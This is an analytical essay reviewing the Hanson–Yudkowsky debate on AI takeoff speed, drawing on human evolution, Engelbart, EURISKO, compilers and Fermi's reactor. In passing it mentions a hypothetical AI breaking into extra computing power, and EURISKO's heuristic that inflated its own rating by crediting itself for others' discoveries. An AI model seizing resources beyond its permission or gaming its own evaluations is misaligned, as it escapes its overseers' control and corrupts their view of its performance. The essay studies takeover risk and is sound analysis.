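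When the Skeptic asks why chimpanzees could not keep up with humans, the Believer offers several guesses. One is that learning compounds during childhood, because what an animal knows helps it learn more. If two young animals start with equal knowledge, and one's grows by 20% a year and the other's by 30%, the second knows more than three times as much after 15 years. Slightly better abstraction might also let a mind skip far more bad ideas, or a brain might become powerful enough to control its own thinking. Thinking might have a critical threshold, so that lacking a single component makes a large difference in ability. Or our ancestors might have begun a long series of linked genetic changes that chimpanzees did not. The Believer adds that all of these may be true and that their effects may multiply.

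Yudkowsky developed the last guess the next day in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Perhaps our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds helped them to model their own, which led to language, then to politics, then to stronger selection for outwitting others, and finally to a sexual preference for wit. He called this an "unoriginal guess" and said that we could hardly learn the order of events from fossils. He argued that such a cascade can produce what looks like a sudden jump even when natural selection works at a constant rate. He compared it to falling up the stairs, where each step makes the next more likely. He also warned that this was a single case, and that the process behind it was very different from human thought.

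These guesses about what caused the gap between chimpanzees and humans have different implications for AI. If gains from learning compound, any mind that learned faster than its rivals would benefit, including one far beyond ours, whereas crossing a threshold helps only once. Yudkowsky did not choose between them, so his argument depends on the size of the gap and not on a theory of its cause.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks larger than it would if more of our relatives had survived. Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other kinds of human lived within the last 100,000 years, and Neanderthals controlled fire and made sophisticated stone tools. If they were all still alive, the difference would probably look more gradual. That weakens the case for a discontinuity, but it offers little reassurance about a takeover. Neanderthals were far closer to us than chimpanzees are, and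 they disappeared about 40,000 years ago as our species spread, leaving a little of their DNA in people alive today. It is unclear how much of their disappearance was due to our having better minds, because Neanderthals were also few and inbred.

### How similar the genomes are

The 95% figure is defensible but not the usual one. It probably goes back to a 2002 estimate by the biologist Roy Britten, who counted both the letters of DNA that differ and those that one species has and the other lacks. Counting only the mismatched letters in the parts that can be aligned gives a higher similarity. The first chimpanzee genome paper, in 2005, found a difference of 1.23%. *MUMmer4* (2018), which describes a program for comparing genomes, aligned 2.78 billion letters of the human genome, about 90% of it, with the chimpanzee genome and found that 98.07% were the same, leaving about 54 million differences.

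*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) includes the repetitive stretches that earlier projects mostly left out, and reports greater divergence. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with another. This range covers several ape species, though people sometimes quote it as the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Part of it comes from the difficulty of matching repetitive DNA. The researchers date the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, slightly earlier than Yudkowsky's figure of five million years.

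None of these percentages measures how different the brains are, because much of the genome has no known function and a single gene can have a large effect. Humans have a gene called *ARHGAP11B* that chimpanzees lack. In 2020 researchers reported that when they added it to marmoset fetuses, the animals' cortex grew larger and began to fold. They did not let the fetuses come to term, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been cleverer.

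The Skeptic infers that sharing 95% of the DNA means having 95% of the ability, which would be a mistake whatever the true percentage of shared DNA. Yudkowsky later compared this to dialling his phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% like him.

### The debate at Jane Street

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about chimpanzees at much greater length in their 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Much of the argument was about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the general design that lets a mind learn and think, while Hanson thought it was mainly content, the vast number of particular things a mind knows and can do.

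Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could design a city with better roads, subways and pipes and build it in the desert, but few people would move there. He argued that New York is a good city because so many people there do so many specific things. Similarly, an AI in a basement might have a better design than a human brain, but it would start out knowing almost nothing and have to catch up with everyone else.

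Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have content that humans lack, such as how to fish for ants with a stick, but that this gives them no advantage in any branch of science. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he thought at least 90% was junk, so the instructions for the whole body would fit into 75 megabytes or less. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more major insights, and certainly not a thousand.

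The small size of the genome is a good reason to think that evolution did not produce a huge program for the brain. But it also supports Hanson, because an adult knows far more than 75 megabytes of instructions could specify, and must have learned most of it. Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to settle how much a better learner gains over a merely well-informed one, and the genome provides little evidence about that.

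When pressed to say what had happened between chimpanzees and humans, Hanson said that humans had developed the ability to transmit culture. Language let them pass on insights and accumulate them socially instead of in their genes. He also thought people underrated chimpanzees, which he said could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, but like most animals they are not. He said a chimpanzee might work well for a couple of hours but smash everything some time the next week.

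Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that plenty of laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence, but he did not answer the question. Dogs take orders far better than chimpanzees do and still can't do science, which suggests that domestication would not be enough.

Hanson gave a better answer a few days later in *Debating Yudkowsky*. People of low intelligence can't work at the top levels of human society either, and nobody thinks they lack a special piece of brain architecture, so chimpanzees' failure at science need not mean that they lack one. He explained human success by language, free hands and wide travels, which made culture more precise and more useful. He wrote that culture brings only minor benefits until its support reaches a threshold. Once humans passed that threshold, chimpanzees could neither copy them nor work alongside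 them well enough to share in the gains.

Hanson also replied to Yudkowsky's other reasons for expecting big undiscovered insights into how to build a mind. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might suggest a single underlying ability. Hanson thought the pattern could also arise because people who are clever in different ways marry each other. Yudkowsky had pointed to the many simple reasoning problems that people reliably get wrong. Hanson replied that a mind has to balance accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it wasn't clear these errors did much harm in ordinary life.

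Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the motion suggests. An audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt that it could, and thought a phone-sized one probably could too. He also accepted that whole-brain emulation has a sharp threshold, as in Yudkowsky's phone number analogy, because an almost correct emulation is useless while a correct one works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a team built the first correct emulation, that team could run many copies very fast. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected sufficient computing power to be the last of the required technologies to arrive.

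Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. Hanson counted this as a win, though he doubted it showed much about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The larger effect was that 20 fewer people had an opinion.

### How much of human power is culture

The best evidence for Hanson's explanation is what happens to clever people who lack the right culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected many such cases in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They had seen the local Yandruwandha people eat cakes made from a fern called nardoo, so they gathered and ate large amounts of it. But raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they did not know how the Yandruwandha prepared it. They grew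 weaker while eating their fill, and both died. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Henrich also describes a group of Inuit in north-western Greenland who lost many of their most knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors' brains had not changed, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or the spears they had used for fishing. They went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

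Comparisons with apes also suggest that human children have a particular advantage in learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues reported a long series of tests on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and chimpanzees did equally well, getting about two-thirds right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. The comparison probably favors the apes because most of them were much older than the children, though they also had to learn from a human instead of another ape, which put them at a disadvantage.

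In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues tested whether groups of chimpanzees and groups of children could build on earlier solutions to a puzzle box. The box had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. Of 33 chimpanzees, only one reached the third stage in 30 hours. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees almost never did. Children who received more of this help got further.

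Temperament also matters, as Hanson thought. Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello showed in 2006 that two chimpanzees could pull in a tray of food together, but mainly if they tolerated eating side by side. Pairs that didn't tolerate each other usually failed, even when the same chimpanzees had succeeded with other partners. In *Out of Our Minds*, Woods and Hare also treat cooperation as central to human success, but they attribute it to a change in our brains after the split from other apes. A change in temperament is still a change in the brain, so Hanson's explanation doesn't really avoid one.

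Better brains and better culture are also hard to separate because each is of little use without the other. Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, whom he called probably the world's smartest chimpanzee, though Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species. Kanzi learned to use symbols as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. In a study published in 1993, he responded correctly to 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly better than a two-year-old girl. He was surrounded by human culture and cooperated with people for decades, but never got much beyond that level.

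The evidence suggests that both brains and culture matter. The lost explorers show that people can achieve little in a strange place with their brains alone, and Kanzi shows that an ape's brain can take in only a little of human culture. Henrich thinks culture and brains evolved together, because once there was something worth learning, better learners had more children.

This doesn't get rid of the discontinuity. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and adds one new unit of its own. Knowledge then levels off where losses equal additions:

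$$K = rK + 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each generation adds one unit of knowledge, a species that keeps half of what it knew ends up with two units, one that keeps 90% ends up with ten, and one that keeps 99% ends up with a hundred. A modest improvement in learning from others can therefore greatly increase what a species knows, without a comparable increase in how clever its members are. Yudkowsky was right that a small change can have a huge effect, but that change may have been in learning from others, as Hanson argued.

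### Whether it could happen again

If culture caused the jump, the gain might have happened only once, because humans have already invented cumulative culture and a better AI can't invent it again. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, states this objection more fully than Hanson ever had. It points out that humans outdo chimpanzees partly because there are so many more of us and because we can talk to each other. The more of our success we credit to numbers and language, the less we can credit to better individual brains. Humans may also have crossed a threshold of abstraction, since some of us can learn linear algebra and no chimpanzee can. If humans have already crossed the thresholds of both culture and abstraction, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is very weak evidence of what an AI would gain from a better mind.

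Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed such thresholds, but he doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way over them. Humans share knowledge slowly, in words, and every child has to start from the beginning. Thousands of AIs as capable as Einstein might copy complete skills directly from one another. He then raised the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

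Which of these is right depends on how knowledge accumulates. In the model above, the gains grow as copying approaches perfection, so that improving it from 99% to 99.9% raises the total from 100 units to 1,000. But people already have libraries and computers, which lose very little, so machines would gain less from remembering better than from learning and discovering faster. Yudkowsky is probably right that important improvements remain, but it's much less clear that any of them would be as large as the one that separated us from the other apes, and we can't learn that from the history of our species.

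Hanson thought such improvements were rare. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he agreed that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But dozens of factors had become more or less important over the last few million years, and growth had greatly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom unless there was a particular reason to expect it to. This is a fair starting point, but an AI that redesigns its own mind could get better at redesigning it, which is a rather good candidate for such a reason.

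### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also has an argument about brain size that doesn't depend on dividing the credit between brains and culture. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. Natural selection should roughly balance these uses, so that a little more energy brings the same benefit wherever it goes. If a mutation improves the brain's wiring so it can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, and extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink and free the energy for something else. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains were still providing extra thinking, and that this thinking was still bringing substantial benefits.

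Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. If lamps become more efficient, people may spend less on lighting, or they may light so many more rooms that they spend more.

A little calculus shows how much the argument proves. Suppose a brain that uses energy *E* does an amount of thinking $C = AE$, where *A* is the efficiency of its wiring, and let $V(C)$ be the benefit of that thinking for survival and reproduction. One more unit of energy then brings a benefit of $A\,V'(AE)$. When the wiring improves, this benefit changes at the rate

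$$\frac{d}{dA}\big[A\,V'(AE)\big] = V'(C) + C\,V''(C) = \frac{d}{dC}\big[C\,V'(C)\big]$$

The quantity $C\,V'(C)$ measures the benefit of a given percentage increase in thinking. So better wiring leads to a bigger brain only if each extra 1% of thinking is worth more than the 1% before it. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of thinking, each doubling is worth the same and the brain stays the same size. If it rises with the square root, each extra unit of thinking is worth less than the last, but the brain still grows. The growth of the brain therefore rules out sharply diminishing returns, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but not mild ones.

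The argument also assumes that better wiring made brains grow. Brains might have grown because food became easier to get, through cooking and a diet with more meat. Humans burn about 400 more calories a day than chimpanzees of similar size. Brains might also have grown because thinking became more useful, for instance because there was more culture to learn. In either case, the growth would be little evidence that the wiring had improved.

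The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability must come from better wiring, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. This is not a strong argument, since the extra food a larger brain needs and the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies may have slowed the evolution of larger brains.

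More recent measurements mostly indicate that the human brain is a larger version of the chimpanzee brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. A chimpanzee probably has about a third as many. A 2018 comparison of brain scans found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up about 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex's grey matter in humans as in chimpanzees.

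Yudkowsky had expected chimpanzee and human brains to look alike because complex organs evolve slowly. If one gene is useful only in the presence of another, it can't spread until the other is common. A complex new organ needs many such steps in sequence, and there have been only a few hundred thousand generations since the two lineages split. He took the similarity as good news for anyone hoping to improve on the brain, because it meant large gains had come from small changes. But it is equally good evidence that much of the gain came from size, and that anyone trying to repeat it might need much more hardware.

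He did show that the extra hardware need not be astronomical. Our ancestors got from ape-like abilities to ours with a brain only a few times larger. At least for the range between apes and humans, that refutes the extreme version of the claim that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power, which some people use to dismiss superhuman AI.

The later history of the brain fits less well with the idea that returns kept rising. Our ancestors' brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, but farming began less than 12,000 years ago, and people built no cities for more than 95% of the time they had full-sized brains. Neanderthals' brains were at least as large as ours. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the benefits of larger brains may have levelled off, but noted that this could be because cleverness had stopped leading to more children. For example,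 the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person they had ever met, had only one child.

Differences between living people also suggest that brain size has only a small effect on intelligence. Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3. A large review in 2015 found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Some healthy people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

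### Whether evolution was selecting for the right thing

Paul Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having taken over the case for gradual progress from Hanson. Christiano accepted that simple changes had made humans enormously more powerful than chimpanzees. But in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argued that such changes could go unused for millions of years, because chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or culture.

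If a breeder selects dogs for coat colour for a hundred generations and then starts selecting for speed, the dogs will get faster very quickly at first, because the easy improvements have not been used up. A breeder who had selected for speed from the start would see steadier progress. Christiano thought AI developers were like the second breeder, since they want their systems to be useful at every stage. He added that humans are not nearly so far ahead of chimpanzees at the tasks for which evolution did select chimpanzees.

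This explains why the jump was so large without assuming that intelligence itself has a threshold. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also traces the jump to peculiarities of evolution. AI systems already learn from human writing, so they can't repeat the gain our ancestors made when they began to pass on what they had learned.

The best answer to Christiano accepts his account of evolution but questions his account of developers. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether people will really pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs as it becomes available. A commenter there who defends Christiano agrees that this is the question, since simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed. Developers mostly select for what they can measure and sell. If a change brings no visible benefit until several others are in place, they may overlook it as evolution did,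 and the first team to combine them could gain a great deal at once. This is less likely than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. It is also less of a worry now than in 2008, when most AI projects worked on narrow problems, because the leading laboratories now build general-purpose systems and test them on a wide range of human work.

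## Engelbart, EURISKO and the optimizing compiler

Human evolution is an imperfect analogy for deliberate engineering because natural selection does not plan ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about a few cases in which people deliberately built tools for improving tools. These cases are much closer to an AI project, and none of them ended in a takeover.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began the November debate by discussing tools in general. In his terms, one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set may improve very quickly. Hanson thought nearly all such bursts of improvement ended too soon to change the growth rate of the world economy.

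Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, plans to spend millions on such a circle of tools. It may sell minor patents but will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. Hanson asked readers to judge the plan as venture capitalists, since even a tiny chance of so large a prize might justify investing. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool could convince him only with something that looked much larger than the invention of farming. He would also distrust the company if it talked about return on investment, because people who really expected to take over the world would not act that way.

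The next day, Hanson named the engineer Douglas Engelbart as the person he thought had come closest to trying it. Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools that would make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He had in mind a whole way of working that would combine hunches and trial and error with better notation and powerful machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them.

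Hanson thought Engelbart's position was close to ideal for an UberTool. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team that built tools to help it build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even after travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. He therefore asked why anyone should find the same plan more believable when the team consists of AIs, or of a single AI.

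The loss of funding weakens this test, because the plan was never completed. The years before the loss provide better evidence. Engelbart's team already had its own tools then, but as far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. One reader objected that UberTool had succeeded, since modern computing, including the machines that help design new chips, was much what Engelbart had wanted. But that took thousands of companies several decades, which is how Hanson expected such progress to happen.

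### The compiler and the reactor

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had improved one another too weakly. He used *k* for the strength of this feedback, defined as the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. His example of a low *k* is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes them run faster.

A compiler is a program, so programmers can run it on itself. The new copy runs faster but follows the same logic, so compiling it again produces the same program. GCC's developers use this to check their widely used compiler. They make it compile itself repeatedly and treat any difference between the second and third versions as a sign of a bug.

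Yudkowsky noticed an exception. A compiler might run out of time before it had tried every improvement it could find, and a faster copy would then get through more of them. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the gain is proportional to how much searching it does. The faster copy does 1.2 times as much searching, which makes the next copy 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster. Each pass adds only a fifth of what the last one added, so the compiler's speed, as a multiple of the original, approaches

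$$1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.2} = 1.25$$

The compiler never gets more than 25% faster, however often it compiles itself, because *k* here is 0.2. For any *k* below one, the sum is $1/(1-k)$, the same formula as for knowledge that each generation partly forgets. If *k* is one or more, the sum has no limit. But the gains can be large even when *k* is below one. A *k* of 0.9 would make the compiler ten times as fast, and a *k* of 0.99 would make it a hundred times as fast.

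The letter *k* comes from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers.

On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team slowly withdrew the last neutron-absorbing rod. Each time they moved it, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another 12 inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes, with *k* at 1.0006. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or about 16,000-fold growth.

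Uranium atoms still split in the same way, but anyone who had watched 56 layers do nothing dramatic and expected much the same from the 57th would have been badly wrong. If self-improving programs have a similar threshold, a long record of programs that stalled is a poor guide to what the next one will do.

Yudkowsky thought extra hardware might be enough to carry a program across the threshold, much as enlarging a nuclear pile can start a chain reaction because each neutron passes more uranium and is more likely to split an atom. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the changes it had already planned. It might rent, or break into, ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and each improvement to its code would then apply to far more hardware.

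However, *k* doesn't measure how long a round takes. When *k* is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. In Fermi's reactor, those rounds took two minutes because each lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a round of AI research lasted a month, the same *k* would produce one doubling in 96 years. A fast takeoff therefore requires very short rounds or a *k* well above one.

Fermi could also calculate *k* in advance, because uranium atoms split in much the same way every time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so its progress would be far less regular. The reactor illustrates well how a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show how close any AI is to one.

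### Why a mouse was not "recursive enough"

To explain Engelbart's failure, Yudkowsky divided the causes of human achievements into five levels. He called the boundaries semi-arbitrary.

| Level | What it is in humans |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which designed the brain |
| Cognitive | The brain's own methods of thinking, mostly hidden from its owner |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out, such as science |
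| Knowledge | For example, how gravity works or how much weight steel can support |
| Object level | A particular problem, such as building a bridge |

Each level helps to produce the ones below it, so Yudkowsky expected changes near the top to have the greatest effects. Engelbart's tools helped people with problems near the bottom but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky wrote that "we would have had a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point.

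Yudkowsky suspected that Engelbart had expected too much because, like most AI researchers of his time, he thought of intelligence mainly as the handling of symbols, which computers do well. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. In his example, Engelbart expects cutting and pasting text to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments. The productivity gain in designing better computers would be just as small.

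A small team also relies on progress made elsewhere. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, tools that make it 50% more productive speed up that progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought such a team might as well sell its tools. He did not think Engelbart could have outpaced the rest of the world even by making his own chips and electricity, because using computers to make computers was too weak a feedback loop.

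Hanson was surprised when Yudkowsky put the advantage of a computer at about 10%. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the gain in intelligence. He accepted that computers helped far more with some tasks, such as difficult calculations, but he cared only about gains that people could reinvest in making still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

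This account of why Engelbart did not take over the world is convincing, but it is fairly close to Hanson's. In both accounts, a small team depends too much on other people's work. The two men disagreed about whether an AI could do that work itself. Yudkowsky thought a mind able to automate more and more of it would be in a completely different position from Engelbart, whereas Hanson expected even such a mind to need thousands of small insights from outside.

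The five levels don't settle this. Farming and industry changed nothing above the middle of the table, yet economic growth became many times faster. Neither would have been possible without the human brain, as Yudkowsky could reply, but that does not show that the next change to a mind must have a larger effect than the next change to what minds know.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO came closer to rewriting its own reasoning. It grew out of AM, a program he wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about which topics looked promising and which experiments to try. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another field.

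EURISKO revised its own rules. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Some of its rules were for improving other rules, and they could also apply to themselves. Lenat (1983) describes results in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and the discovery of heuristics that help discover heuristics.

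EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the national championship in San Mateo, California, on the Fourth of July weekend of 1981. Players had to design a fleet with an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, following hundreds of pages of rules. Lenat won with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed, although the program had never played against a human. He had let it test designs against one another at night and weeded out the poor ideas himself in the mornings. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO the rest.

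Yudkowsky considered EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI built by 2008, and "more recursive than either humans or natural selection". But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and eventually even Lenat could not push it further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. EURISKO changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, so it searched very slowly.

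Lenat's first explanation was about how his programs represented concepts. AM used the programming language LISP, in which a small change to a mathematical definition often produces another sensible one. To check whether two lists are the same, a program can compare their first items, then do the same with the rest. If AM deleted only the comparison, it got a test of whether the lists had the same length, which is a step towards the concept of number. Heuristics were more complicated, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reports the lesson that a discovery program needs a close match between the form and meaning of its concepts. According to Yudkowsky, most of the conceptual work on EURISKO went into writing heuristics that could modify themselves without breaking.

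EURISKO could also misjudge its own heuristics. Lenat found that one had earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. An AI that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell what counts as an improvement, and EURISKO depended partly on Lenat for that.

By the time of the debate, Lenat had concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers paid too much attention to architecture. In 1984 he had started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found Lenat's view reasonable, and thought anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take its inventor's conclusion seriously. If architecture mattered less than people thought, a single project was also less likely to get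 far ahead by finding a better architecture.

Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life. In his view, Cyc contained almost no knowledge, only English words arranged in structures. He proposed replacing all the words in a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard or spoke became a random symbol. Yudkowsky's test is therefore too strict, although he was right to doubt the project. Cyc never became able to take over its own learning. This is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but Lenat could still be right that AIs needed far more knowledge.

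EURISKO slightly favors Hanson. It is the debate's closest precedent for a program that rewrites itself, and it stalled. Yudkowsky's explanation, that *k* was below one, was consistent, but he would have said the same of any program that stalled. Still, he never claimed that self-modification was enough, and a weak program's failure is poor evidence about a much stronger one, just as a pile with 20 layers of uranium is poor evidence about one with 57.

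The case is also less solid than its fame suggests. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) objects that, as far as its author knows, nobody had ever confirmed Lenat's results. It suggests that EURISKO may have been like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. The worry is reasonable because Lenat himself chose which ideas to keep, and it makes the program's success less certain than its failure to take off.

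### What counts as recursive

When Yudkowsky called the mouse insufficiently recursive, Hanson asked why he reserved the word for changes to a mind's architecture. If a better brain was recursive because it helped to make still better brains, Hanson asked, why weren't better tools recursive too? He argued that many important innovations had let people usefully change things they couldn't before, and that each had opened up new ways to improve everything else, but growth rates had very rarely risen as a result.

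Yudkowsky answered in "Recursive Self-Improvement", on 1 December 2008. He imagined asking an AI to write a better method for storing and finding memories. This looks like any other programming task, but the AI uses such a method itself and can install the new one, which gives it a better memory for every later task, including further work on its memory. Solving a problem at the bottom of his table has then changed the top. Farming supported more inventors, but it did not let them rewrite their brains. Yudkowsky insisted that farming and an AI's rewriting of itself were different things, and that people had to accept this before they could argue about whether the two would behave alike.

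Yudkowsky expected them to behave very differently, since he thought people underrated how much their brains contribute. Some readers told him that humanity was already in a foom. He agreed that it was, compared with other species, but wanted to keep the word for something very fast compared with us.

Hanson replied that anyone can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions they choose. In the past, one channel of growth had sometimes opened others, and he asked how similar those cases were to an AI that gets better at changing its own architecture. Yudkowsky thought it a weak response to choose an abstraction too coarse to include the new feedback loop and then extend the old trends. He compared it to applying the gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

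How much each round of improvement adds matters at least as much as how directly a system improves itself. Yudkowsky was right that rewriting a mind differs from inventing a plough, but we can't infer from this which has the larger effect. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules and soon stalled. Farmers didn't redesign their brains, yet they started a growth mode that, on Hanson's figures, was 250 times as fast as the one before.

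Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky turned to the strength of the loop. He had already argued that spending the interest from a single bond is not recursion. He then imagined a man who buys $100 of bonds every year. This is not a feedback loop either, because the man would still buy only $100 of bonds if he unexpectedly received $10,000. Investing 0.1% of everything he earned would create a very weak loop. If he invested half, the windfall would noticeably raise his later income. Yudkowsky proposed testing processes in general this way, by giving them a sudden gain and seeing how much faster they go.

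Yudkowsky applied the test to the chipmaker Intel. He guessed that if its engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, chip speeds would double every 19 months instead of every 18. A reader objected that 1998 computers could not simulate the chips of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at little extra cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had. In his imaginary world where the engineers are programs running on the chips, by contrast, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

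Hanson still could not find a stable definition of "recursive". It might mean that growth accelerates, or that several things help one another to grow, which need not accelerate growth. Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and said that adding a recursion meant making the speed of progress depend on the progress already made, which he described as folding the graph. Hanson pointed out that this is either true of a process or not, so nobody could be "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky then explained that Engelbart had lacked a strong and sustained recursion, and that the question was whether better tools had a tremendous effect on progress or only a fractional one. Hanson asked where the line between the two was, but Yudkowsky never said where it was.

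Kremer's growth equation can supply the missing scale. Suppose the growth rate of chip speed is proportional to the speed of the engineers' own chips, raised to a power *b*. Yudkowsky had guessed that computers from ten years in the future, which would be about a hundred times as fast, would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17. For engineers who run on their own chips, chips 64 times as fast make growth 64 times as fast. The two cases give

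$$b = \frac{\ln(18/17)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.012 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = \frac{\ln 64}{\ln 64} = 1$$

Both loops speed up, and without physical limits each would go through infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 18 months, that time is about 175 years for the first loop and three years for the second. Hanson was therefore right that ordinary tools and self-improving minds can belong on the same scale, and Yudkowsky was right that where they fall on it matters enormously. Nobody in the debate had measured *b* for any real case, which researchers now try to do for AI.

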